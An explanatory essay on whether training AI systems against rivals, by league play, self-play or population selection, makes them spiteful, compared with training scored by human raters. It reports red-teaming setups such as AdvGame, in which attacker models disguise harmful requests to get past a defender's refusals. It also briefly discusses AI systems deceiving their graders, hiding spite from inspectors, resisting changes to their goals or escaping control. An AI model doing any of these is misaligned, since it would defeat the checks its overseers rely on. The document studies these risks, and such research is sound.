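# Does training AIs against each other make them spiteful? Multi-agent and league training compared with single-agent training scored by humans

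## What spite is, and how the three kinds of training score an AI

Most modern AI systems learn at least some of their behaviour through trial and scoring. The system does something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The three kinds of training do this differently. In self-play and league training, the score comes from games against other AIs. In evolution-like selection, developers run many variants of a system side by side and replace the worst scorers with copies of the best. In human scoring, one system works alone and people rate its answers, usually with the help of a second program trained to predict their ratings.

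Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems worry that the choice of training method could affect the finished system's goals. Humans evolved in competition with each other, and they hold grudges, take revenge and persecute outsiders, sometimes even when it ruins them. An AI trained to beat rivals might develop similar tendencies. An AI trained only on scores from human graders might avoid them but develop other faults, such as deceiving the graders. Much of this argument is theory borrowed from economics and evolutionary biology. Judging it requires a definition of spite and a fairly exact account of what each kind of training rewards.

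### Spite, selfishness and punishment

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines an AI system as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what other agents want. "Intrinsic" means that the system treats the other party's loss as a goal in itself, not just as a step towards money or safety. Because the motive need only exist under some conditions, a system that does no harm most of the time can still be spiteful. The definition covers a general wish to see others fail, a wish to hurt whoever has wronged the system, and hostility to members of a particular group. The paper notes that unconditional malice is rare in people, while the desire to punish wrongdoers is very common. Whether AI systems resemble people in this is an open question, but if they do, a spiteful AI would more likely be one that behaves well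 until somebody wrongs it than one that attacks everyone.

A selfish agent pursues its own payoff and is indifferent to everyone else's, while a spiteful agent also values others' losses. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one of them can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. A selfish agent keeps its point. A spiteful agent that values an outcome at its own points minus *k* times the other's puts the value of doing nothing at 10 − 10*k* and of doing the damage at 9 − 7*k*, so it does the damage whenever *k* is above one third. Selfish agents can also do terrible harm, but they do it for gain and stop when the gain goes away.

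This test doesn't work in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The other agent's payoff is always the negative of one's own, so "own payoff minus *k* times the other's" equals (1 + *k*) times own payoff, and an agent that maximises it picks the same moves as a selfish one. A chess program that takes its opponent's queen might be selfish or spiteful, so no record of play in chess or Go can show spite. The evidence has to come from mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

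Punishment is harder to tell apart from spite, since it also involves giving something up to harm someone. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish the two by motive. Someone who punishes uses harm to change how the target behaves later, while someone spiteful treats the harm as the goal. In one of the two animal experiments they cite, chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food in response to theft. In the other, capuchin monkeys did it whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behavior as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. This interpretation is reasonable, but it infers motive from what triggered the behavior, and anyone who tests a machine for spite will face the same difficulty.

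Deterrence is a likely explanation of why people are vengeful. Yet Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which suggests that people do not consciously have deterrence in mind when they take revenge, and sometimes take it where it makes no sense as a deterrent. Vengefulness can therefore benefit people by deterring others, even if they simply want to hurt someone. Similarly, an AI's training may have rewarded one thing while the trained system aims at another.

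Biologists, by contrast, call an act spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) of both the actor and the victim. Motive is irrelevant, so an organism without a brain could act spitefully. Natural selection can favour such an act if the victim is less related to the actor than the average member of the population is, and the actor's own relatives benefit. Watson and colleagues describe examples as extraordinarily rare, partly because researchers can seldom rule out that the actor gains something later. They study psychological spite instead, which is also the relevant sense when the worry is about an AI system's motives. The biological theory is still somewhat useful when competing AIs are near-copies of one another, since copies are the extreme case of relatives.

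Their experiment is a useful model for a test of spite. Participants first earned points in a game. Each could then spend up to 10 of those points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by 3 points for every 1 spent. The choice was final, and the partner, actually a bot, could not respond. Many earlier experiments had let people do damage for free, or had offered only damage or nothing, and some of those had found a lot of damage. Based on that literature, the team expected 10% to 40% of participants to be spiteful. When participants had to give up points and could help as well as harm, they tended towards altruism overall. If an AI destroys value in a test where destruction is free, or is the only interesting thing to do, that is very weak evidence of spite.

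### Policy, reward and the gradient update

The agents are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each available action. This mapping is the agent's policy. The reward is the number the scoring rule assigns to what happened, such as 1 for winning a game or a grade for a chatbot's answer.

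The gradient update links the two. A common form of it is

change in θ ∝ (G − V) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to action *a* in situation *s*. G is the reward that followed and V is the reward that the training system had predicted. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the action becomes more likely. If things went better than predicted, G − V is positive and the nudge goes that way; if they went worse, it goes the opposite way. Training consists of an enormous number of these nudges.

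Reward enters here only as a multiplier on changes to the parameters, so the network need not represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal. An "instinct" in such a system would not be literally inborn, but it could be a disposition that training leaves in the parameters and that operates without calculating its consequences anew. That disposition might be only a habit of giving attacking moves high probabilities in positions like those of training. Or it might be a goal, in which case the network tracks what others are trying to achieve and picks plans that set them back, even in unfamiliar situations. Only the goal would count as spite under the definition above, but behaviour in training may look the same in both cases. Macé and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether networks trained in mixed-motive games form goals that refer to other agents' preferences at all. They say that a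 finding that such networks don't would be a reason to drop the line of work.

All three kinds of training can use the same kind of update. They differ in where G comes from and in what happens to the networks between updates.

### Self-play and the AlphaStar league

In self-play, a system plays against current or earlier versions of itself. It needs no human opponents, and the opposition improves as the system does. Its known weakness is that the system can forget how to beat its earlier versions. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account for general readers, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it keeps beating its latest self without improving overall. One remedy is to play against a mixture of all past versions, which researchers call fictitious self-play. DeepMind found that even this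 did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and lose when all their buildings are gone.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes league training in detail. The agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone put them above roughly 84% of ranked human players. Twelve copies then trained in competition for 44 days. At the end of a match, an agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Agents could also earn smaller rewards for following a strategy sampled from human games, and they were penalized for drifting from the imitation policy. The match reward didn't depend on the margin of victory, so agents got no bonus for destroying more than they needed to win, but an agent could gain a point only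 if its opponent lost one.

The league held three types of agent, which differed in whom they played and how long they lasted.

| Agent type | Number | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% of games: the latest main agents. 50%: all past players, hardest first. 15%: past players it has forgotten how to beat, and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
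| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents, or sometimes earlier versions of them while it wins under 20% of games | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players, hardest first | After it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

"Hardest first" means that the matchmaker is more likely to pick harder opponents. If an agent beats a given opponent with probability *x*, the matchmaker picks that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *x*) raised to some power *p*. When *p* is 2, an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.01 and one that it beats 30% of the time gets 0.49, so the harder opponent turns up 49 times as often. The agent therefore has to improve against the opponents it loses to most often.

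The exploiters greatly improved performance in a smaller version of the experiment. Main agents alone reached 1,540 on the Elo scale, the rating system from chess. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play scored nearly as high as main agents alone, at 1,519, but forgot a lot of what they had learned. Averaged over training, they won 46% of games against the past version that was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for agents trained with a mix of self-play and the weighted scheme.

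DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. The comparison fits the designers' purpose better than the exploiter's score, because a main exploiter earns its +1 by beating main agents and gets nothing for making them stronger. It is as clear a case as any in the field of an agent trained purely to frustrate one particular party. The league limited any lasting effect of this training by resetting each main exploiter to the imitation parameters once it had done its job. The main agents were never reset. They kept whatever they had learned over 44 days of contest, and they were the agents that DeepMind sent to play humans. They are therefore the place to look for a lasting disposition, though StarCraft matches could not reveal one because they are zero-sum.

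### Selection among variants

When an agent in training lost a game in the AlphaStar league, the gradient update changed its parameters, but a copy of the winner did not replace it. Population-based training adds this kind of replacement. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) use gradient updates to train a group of networks, between 10 and 80 in their game experiments, each with different training settings, such as the size of the updates. From time to time, the procedure ranks the networks by recent score and replaces the parameters and settings of each network in the bottom 20% with those of a randomly chosen network in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and training continues.

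This resembles breeding, except that random changes affect only the settings, while gradient updates change the parameters. A network also passes on what it has learned during training, which animals cannot do through their genes. The method raised average performance on a set of four Atari games from 147% of the human level to 181%.

Scoring in such a population is relative, because survival depends on how each member's result ranks against the others. On Atari, though, each network played its own copy of the game and could not affect the rest. The bottom fifth were removed, and a network could avoid this only by playing better.

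That changes when members of the population play in the same matches. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents on Capture the Flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Matches were two against two, with players drawn from the population, so a partner in one match could be an opponent in the next. The procedure periodically used Elo ratings to estimate how a team of copies of one agent would do against a team of copies of another. An agent that did worse in this estimate copied the other's policy and, more unusually, its internal reward.

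Agents trained only on whether they won or lost after five minutes of play learned nothing, because that result gave them too little information. The designers therefore gave each agent a table that turned 13 kinds of game points, such as those for capturing a flag, into rewards during the game. Gradient updates trained the agent to maximise these rewards, and selection favoured the tables of agents that won. When an agent copied a table, each entry had a 5% chance of rising or falling by a fifth. Evolution plausibly gave animals hunger in a similar way, as an immediate reward that stands in for something that matters later. The table is about as close to an inherited drive as anything in this literature.

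Selection could conceivably produce a table that rewards an agent for an opponent's setback in itself. But the agents also had team-mates, and selection would have worked against a table that rewarded setbacks to everyone. The trained agent acts from its policy and no longer needs the table, so even a table that rewarded opponents' setbacks for their own sake would not show what the policy had learned. The experiment cannot settle whether the agents became spiteful, because it tested skill at a game that was zero-sum between the teams.

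### Human scoring

Human scoring starts from the observation that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks one. The standard mathematics, which Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, set out as background, assumes that every answer has a hidden score R and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

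P(*y* beats *y′*) = σ(R(*y*) − R(*y′*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers score the same, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on many of these choices until it can assign an R to answers no person has seen.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward procedure described above, then trains the language model. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient updates make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier reference version discourages strange text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs.

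When human raters compare two answers, the losing answer usually comes from the same system as the winning one, or from an earlier state of that system. The system therefore has no rival whose prospects it could damage. This is the main structural reason to expect less spite from human scoring than from scoring that selects among rival agents, and it doesn't depend on the raters being wise or kind. A system scored this way can still learn to please or mislead its raters, and it can still learn spite from vindictive human material in its training data.

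### Who does the scoring now

"Human scoring" has become a loose term. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics. Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where a machine can compare an answer with a known solution. A rubric lists explicit criteria for quality, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one.

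A single model's training can combine these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released language model, describes using a task-specific checker for every request whose answer a machine can verify. For other requests, an AI grader trained on preference pairs compares the model's answer with a fixed reference answer. During the grader's own training, another AI checker penalises it for reaching the right preference by faulty reasoning. Research reports go to an AI judge that marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims get zero. People may have produced the preference pairs, but machines do the day-to-day scoring. The model still works alone and is scored against a standard, and no rival gains or loses by what it does.

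The largest developers disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's text data, without specifying whether the preferences came from people or AI graders. The model's system card has a section on crowd workers, so Anthropic evidently still uses paid human labour. No developer seems to have made public how much of a leading model's training is scored by people and how much by AI graders or automatic checks.

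### Attackers and defenders

Safety work has brought competition into language-model training. Developers want a model that refuses dangerous requests even when they are disguised, and one way to get it is to train a second model to disguise them. Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, do this in AdvGame. An attacker model rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning, and a defender model answers it. An AI judge compares pairs of answers and prefers those that steer safely away from harmful requests and those that help with harmless ones. Both models learn at the same time from the judge's choices.

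An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, made the game zero-sum, so the attacker gained whenever the defender did badly. Paulus and colleagues object that the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to make a particular mistake, either complying with a harmful request or dodging a harmless one. Their reasons are practical and unrelated to spite, but someone worried about spite would also move in this direction, from rewarding the attacker for any failure by the defender to rewarding it for a specified result.

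AdvGame also keeps attacker and defender as separate networks, whereas Self-RedTeam trains one network in both roles. The AdvGame paper argues that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted the right way is bound to be unsafe as a defender. In a standard set of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against the original, 16.8% against the Self-RedTeam version and 4.7% against the AdvGame version. Much of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam probably comes from the judging and training method. Attacks still succeeded 14.9% of the time against a variant closer to Self-RedTeam, which had separate networks and the new reward but used numerical grades instead of comparisons. Live competition did help on another set of attacks, which succeeded 16.6% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 8.5% against one whose attacker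 kept learning. But a second small model, Llama3.1-8B, became less willing to answer harmless requests, with compliance on one test dropping from 98.8% to 69.9%. None of these figures measures whether either network came to value the other's failure.

In a 2023 forum discussion of the essay by Macé and colleagues, a commenter objected that human spite is a fair guide to AI only if training includes a phase in which agents compete, and that the training of language models so far had none. That is no longer true of all language models. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are competitive phases, and SPIRAL trains a language model by self-play in zero-sum games. The objection may still be largely right about the models most people use. The disclosures above describe graders and checkers and give no sign of a league or a population of rivals behind a flagship model, though they contain too little detail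 to rule one out. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on coordinating several agents at once, but that doesn't show that the model trained against other agents.

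## The view that competition between AIs selects for spite

Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflict between AI systems could lead to catastrophe, make the fullest case for this view. They start from the idea that in some settings a wish to hurt others could produce good scores, so training could strengthen it even though no developer wanted it. Economists who study the evolution of preferences reason similarly. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), they hold that preferences spread or die out through the behaviour they cause, and that selection need not favour a preference for success itself.

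### Four ways training could produce spite

Spite might benefit an agent because other agents can see it. If they know that an agent doesn't mind being harmed in a fight, they may give in to it sooner, so training would favour the trait as a commitment device. Spite favoured for this reason could still be intrinsic, though a reader of the essay objected that spite used as a tool isn't. As with hunger, the reason selection favours a trait need not be the agent's own reason. An agent could simply want to hurt whoever crosses it, and keep that trait because it happened to win concessions in training. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, acknowledges that models of this process make the substantial assumption that agents know each other's preferences.

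Training could also reward spite without anyone noticing. Suppose developers run several agents in a shared environment and keep only the one with the highest score. An agent can win by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's, so a wish to see others do badly would help it get selected. Macé and colleagues call such a wish a direct proxy for reward. They extend the idea to any training in which the best available move is to harm another player, which includes zero-sum games.

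An AI could instead learn spite from people. If it imitates someone who retaliates even when there is nothing to gain, a vengeful goal would fit the demonstrations well. It might also wrongly infer spite from people who aren't spiteful. For example, negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's gain must come at their expense, and an AI that learned from them might infer that they want the other side to lose.

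Finally, a system can learn something that works in training and misapply it elsewhere. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate under a "grim trigger", a rule by which a single betrayal ends cooperation forever. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. After training, the agents still have a threat far harsher than deterrence requires, and the first betrayal or misunderstanding sets it off. A network may also learn a plain desire to punish more easily than it learns to calculate which punishments are worthwhile.

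The commitment and proxy routes require training with other agents to intimidate or beat. Spite from human data or bad generalisation can arise in any system, including a chatbot trained alone on people's ratings. So the view implies only that competition adds two possible sources of spite to those such a chatbot already has.

To make spite less likely in competitive training, Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. For human data, they suggest filtering out spiteful material and telling the people who provide demonstrations what kind to give. They make an exception for safety methods that need opponents, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other. Developers could therefore follow most of this advice and still train many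 agents together.

### Why spite would be worse than indifference

An AI that is indifferent to people might take resources they need, but it would have no reason to make anyone suffer for the sake of it. A spiteful AI might have suffering as a goal. Macé and colleagues also worry that spite makes destructive conflict between AIs more likely.

Suppose two AIs must divide 10 units of a resource, either by agreeing on a split or by fighting. A fight destroys 4 units and gives each side an even chance of taking the remaining 6. A selfish agent expects 3 units from fighting, so it accepts any offer above 3. The two agents together expect 6 units from fighting, which leaves 4 to bargain over.

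Now suppose that each agent values an outcome at its own units minus *k* times the other's. An offer of *x* units is worth *x* − *k*(10 − *x*) to it, and a fight is worth 3 − 3*k* on average. It therefore accepts the offer only if

*x* ≥ (3 + 7*k*) / (1 + *k*)

When *k* is one half, each agent demands at least 4.33 units, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks from 4 units to 1.33. When *k* is 1, both accept only an exactly even split. A fight still destroys as much as before, and each agent loses 2 units on average compared with an even split. But when *k* is one half, this counts as a loss of only 1, because the opponent loses 2 as well. Winning is also more attractive, since the opponent ends up with nothing. Real agents are uncertain about what the other side will accept, so they are more likely to misjudge it and fight when the range of acceptable deals is narrower.

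If neither AI in a conflict cares what people want, people lose out however the two divide the world. Macé and colleagues therefore worry most about conflicts in which at least one AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want. They add that spite could make aligned AIs less willing to form alliances that would deter misaligned ones.

### Why the target is preferences

Developers can already penalise bad behaviour in training, but Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect preferences to last longer. An agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing what it wants, since it would then stop pursuing its current goals. It has no comparable reason to protect a negotiating tactic, and will drop the tactic when it finds a better one. If developers could make an AI's preferences less spiteful early on, the benefit might therefore persist even if the AI turned out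 to be misaligned and escaped their control.

This plan assumes that people who fail to align an AI could still influence whether it is spiteful. Lukas Finnveden gives a reason to think so in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Human values are complex, and willingness to accept correction may be unnatural for an agent. A lack of spite is much simpler and could plausibly be common under some kinds of training, so developers might achieve it even if they fail to instill the other two.

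Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that reducing spite in misaligned AIs is possible, and that they would abandon the work if it turned out that nobody could predict how training shapes an AI's final goals. They also note that an aligned AI that seems less spiteful may get worse deals from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may know little about what determined the AI's preferences, and they judge the intervention "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". The claim that rivals may know little is in some tension with the commitment route, which requires other agents to see the spite. Both can be true only if agents read each other's preferences better in training than they do afterwards.

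### The human precedent

Humans are the obvious example of intelligent agents produced by long competition, and many are vindictive. In the 2019 review already mentioned, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand base their doubts about deterrence as a motive on several findings, which Macé and colleagues quote. Players in economic games punish partners they know they will never meet again. People who set a punishment pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will deter future offences. Vengeful people often feel less safe than others.

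Hostility to outsiders is the other main precedent. Macé and colleagues note that willingness to do great harm to members of another group is more widespread than general malice, and seems to have played a large part in genocides. Hypotheses for why this willingness evolved include that groups of men competed for mates and that harming outsiders benefited the attackers' relatives. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to train agents in groups that compete for scarce resources, or to keep the groups that outperform the others.

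I think human evolution is good evidence that selection can produce agents that want to hurt others even when they gain nothing by it. It is much weaker evidence that competitive training will do the same to an AI. Human evolution also produced friendship and a willingness to help strangers. There is no comparison group of humans whose ancestors didn't compete, and competition for mates has no clear counterpart in AI training. Macé and colleagues mention religious doctrines of eternal torment as a form of vengeance that no one could have predicted from evolutionary pressures alone. They sensibly conclude that developers should actively test for spite. But if it is so hard to predict what emerges from selection pressures, it is also hard to use those pressures to judge which kind of training is safer.

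Personality surveys offer another kind of human evidence. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler published a study of nine "dark" traits, including spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, they surveyed more than 2,500 people from German online panels. Participants rated statements such as that it is sometimes worth suffering a little to see others get the punishment they deserve. People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the rest. The researchers attribute this to a general tendency to put one's own interests first, whether by ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others. A summary of the study, *the dark core of personality*, lists spitefulness among the traits with the strongest links. A commenter on the essay by Macé and colleagues quotes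 correlations between spitefulness and other traits of 0.74 for psychopathy and 0.59 for both sadism and Machiavellianism.

If these traits also occurred together in AI systems, training that rewarded only ruthlessness might produce spite as a by-product. But the surveys compare people who all share the same evolutionary history, so they can't show that competition caused the cluster. They also rely heavily on self-reports. *Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two traits, using a standard psychopathy checklist, and the results of individual studies vary widely. A language model might still learn the whole cluster from human writing, but that could happen without any competition.

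### How far other researchers go

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call it plausible that evolution selected for vengefulness and for spite towards outgroups in humans, and say that competitive training could select for such traits in AI systems. This could happen if developers select agents on relative performance, or if the agents have opposed objectives, as when several of them try to control a limited resource. The report is not fully independent support, because Clifton is one of its many authors and it cites earlier work by DiGiovanni. It also leaves open how agents rewarded for relative performance compare with agents rewarded for absolute performance.

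The experiments cited for this view offer only indirect evidence. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that repeated play and self-critique made language models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation game, but an agent may bargain aggressively out of selfishness rather than spite. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a repeated social dilemma, a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. Successful strategies could pass to later generations of agents. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60%. The same selection process had different effects on different models. It acted on strategies and didn't retrain the networks, so the result is better evidence about the dispositions that models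 bring to a competition than about those that competition instils.

Finnveden finds it "a-priori plausible" that spite is more likely to arise in AI systems that train only on zero-sum games, and mentions human sadism as a precedent for spite arising naturally. Selfish and spiteful agents make the same moves in such games, so training favours neither. But if the agents also play mixed-motive games and developers score them on their own points, spite loses them points, and training should discourage it unless it wins concessions. Finnveden proposes testing this by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also train on cooperative or mixed-motive ones.

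Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a broader argument for selfishness rather than spite. Natural selection operates wherever variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, since companies will build many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and spread. By selfishness Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, and he says that it "does not require malevolent intentions". Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. The lion gains from the killing, and nothing in the argument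 suggests that he would do it at a net loss to himself.

Hendrycks comes closest to describing spite when he discusses selection between groups, which he says promotes kindness within a group and viciousness towards others. He expects AIs to treat one another as their group and humans as outsiders. But this viciousness could be a means of winning rather than spite.

His argument also complicates the comparison with human scoring, because a system trained alone on human ratings still faces relative selection once it is on the market, as any other system does. It has no rival to damage during training, but after release customers choose between products, and developers copy the successful ones and drop the rest. This is probably a weak source of spite for now, because customers choose mostly on usefulness and price, and a chatbot has few ways to attract them by sabotaging a competitor.

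### What the view has to show

Selfish agents also do harm, so evidence for this view must show that competition produces agents that give something up to cause harm when the harm can't benefit them later. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same mixed-motive games, scoring some by rank and others on their own points, and training a third group of copies alone on human ratings. Each copy would then get the choice that Watson and colleagues gave people, to give up points to help or hurt an anonymous partner who can't respond. The view would gain strong support if the copies scored by rank chose harm more often than the rest, did so in unfamiliar games, and kept doing so after further ordinary training.

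Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that questions like these "remain largely unanswered". Researchers can't answer them by testing finished models. *neuralFOMO* (2025), for example, used a point-allocation game and psychological questionnaires to measure envy in eight leading language models. Llama-4-Maverick showed high envy and chose destructive strategies, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperated consistently. The two models come from different companies and differ in data, size and training, so any of these could explain why they behaved differently.

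## The view that multi-agent training can teach cooperation

Agents can train together in games that require cooperation, such as hunting in pairs or keeping a shared river clean. An agent that harms others for no benefit scores badly in these games. Researchers who see promise in multi-agent training therefore expect its effect on an AI's goals to depend on the game and the reward.

### Hubinger's proposal

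*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one way developers might deliberately use multi-agent training to teach cooperation. They would train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation with other agents and corrigibility, which means tolerating or even assisting human correction. The aim is to imitate the evolutionary forces that made people cooperative. Developers could also reward the agent directly for following human instructions. Before releasing it, they would inspect it with transparency tools, which help work out what a network is computing, and search for situations that make it misbehave. If they found a problem, they would discard the agent and start again.

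Hubinger has serious doubts about this plan. In a complicated environment with many agents, it is hard to predict which behaviour will score best in the long run. Rewarding obedience might produce an agent that wants to be corrected, or one that obeys only because obedience brings it resources. He thinks inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool the inspectors. To prevent deception, developers would probably have to build the checks into training, so that the agent never became deceptive. A spiteful agent would likewise have a reason to hide its spite if it understood that inspectors would discard it.

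The proposal is a sketch, and nobody has built an advanced AI this way. The evidence for the more general claim that training or selection among many agents can favour cooperation comes from simulations and much smaller systems.

### When selection favours concern for others

Selection can favour agents that give weight to others' payoffs, even when it depends only on each agent's own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) show this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, using simulations of a donation game. In each round, a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. If both always give, each gains 1 point per round, but a player does better in any single round by keeping its point.

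A player's strategy consists of five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Players revise these probabilities over time. A selfish learner tries a slightly different strategy and keeps the change if it raises its own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues compare this with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner usually keeps a change if it raises the two players' combined payoff, but when one player is doing much better than the other, it keeps changes that narrow the gap.

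Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs ended up cooperating. If both players start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner has no payoff gap to close and tries cooperating to raise the total. Once its cooperation depends on the other player's last move, the selfish learner also earns the most by cooperating.

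McAvoy and colleagues then had the learning rules compete, with rules that had higher payoffs becoming more common. Selfish learning won when payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps, because it exploits others quickly. Team learning won after about 60 steps, and when learning ran to completion, it could take over from a starting share of one player in a thousand. Selfish learning survived in some other games, mostly ones where selfish players already reach efficient outcomes.

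If this result holds for AI training, developers who rank competing variants after a brief trial could select for exploitation, while those who wait until the variants' relationships settle could select for cooperation. The simulations show that concern for others can beat selfishness, but they included no spiteful learning rule, so they don't show whether spite could have beaten both.

A similar result depends on where agents live. In Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013), in *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences, and Networked Minds*, simulated agents on a grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, a social dilemma in which defecting always pays the individual more. Each agent chooses its moves to maximise

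U = (1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × neighbours' average payoff

where ρ is an inherited "friendliness" between 0 and 1. Only an agent's own payoff affects how many offspring it has. Everyone starts out with ρ at zero, and most mutations reduce it. With the payoffs that Grund and colleagues use, an agent cooperates unconditionally if ρ is above about 0.48. If ρ is between about 0.05 and 0.48, it cooperates when enough of its neighbours do.

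Selfishness prevailed when offspring settled in random places, but when they settled near their parents, friendliness eventually spread through the population within a few generations. One unconditional cooperator, born among agents willing to cooperate conditionally, could set off cooperation throughout the neighbourhood, which then had more offspring. Friendly agents also tended to live next to friendly relatives, which protected them from exploitation. Spite could not evolve in this model either, because ρ could never be negative.

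### Costly attacks in trained networks

Experiments with neural networks can show harmful behaviour more directly. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents, which played two games in groups of five. Agents earned 1 point for each apple they collected. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never grew back once agents had eaten every apple in it. In Cleanup, apples grew only if agents left the orchard to clean a polluted river. In both games, an agent could fire a beam that made it lose 1 point and its target lose 50.

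The researchers gave the agents different social preferences by adding a term to their reward. They represented the division of rewards as an angle θ, whose tangent is the average reward of the others divided by the agent's own. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with a target of 45° wants equal shares, and one with a target of 90° wants everything to go to the others. The agent's full reward was

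U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

where w sets how much the preference counts. The table shows total rewards at the end of training and how equally agents shared them, with 1 meaning perfect equality.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
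| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Selfish agents fired the beam so often early in training that their total rewards were negative. They soon learned to stop, although they never learned to manage the apples or the river well. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that multi-agent training makes agents harmful by default, because the agents had an easy way to do enormous damage and training on their own rewards taught them not to use it.

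Altruistic populations collected far more reward, but a few agents ended up with most of it while the rest worked for their benefit. Mixed populations shared reward more equally and did best in Cleanup. However, McKee and colleagues wrote the preferences into the reward themselves, so the experiment shows how such preferences affect a group rather than how they arise. They also limited the target angles to between 0° and 90°, which excluded agents rewarded when others lose points.

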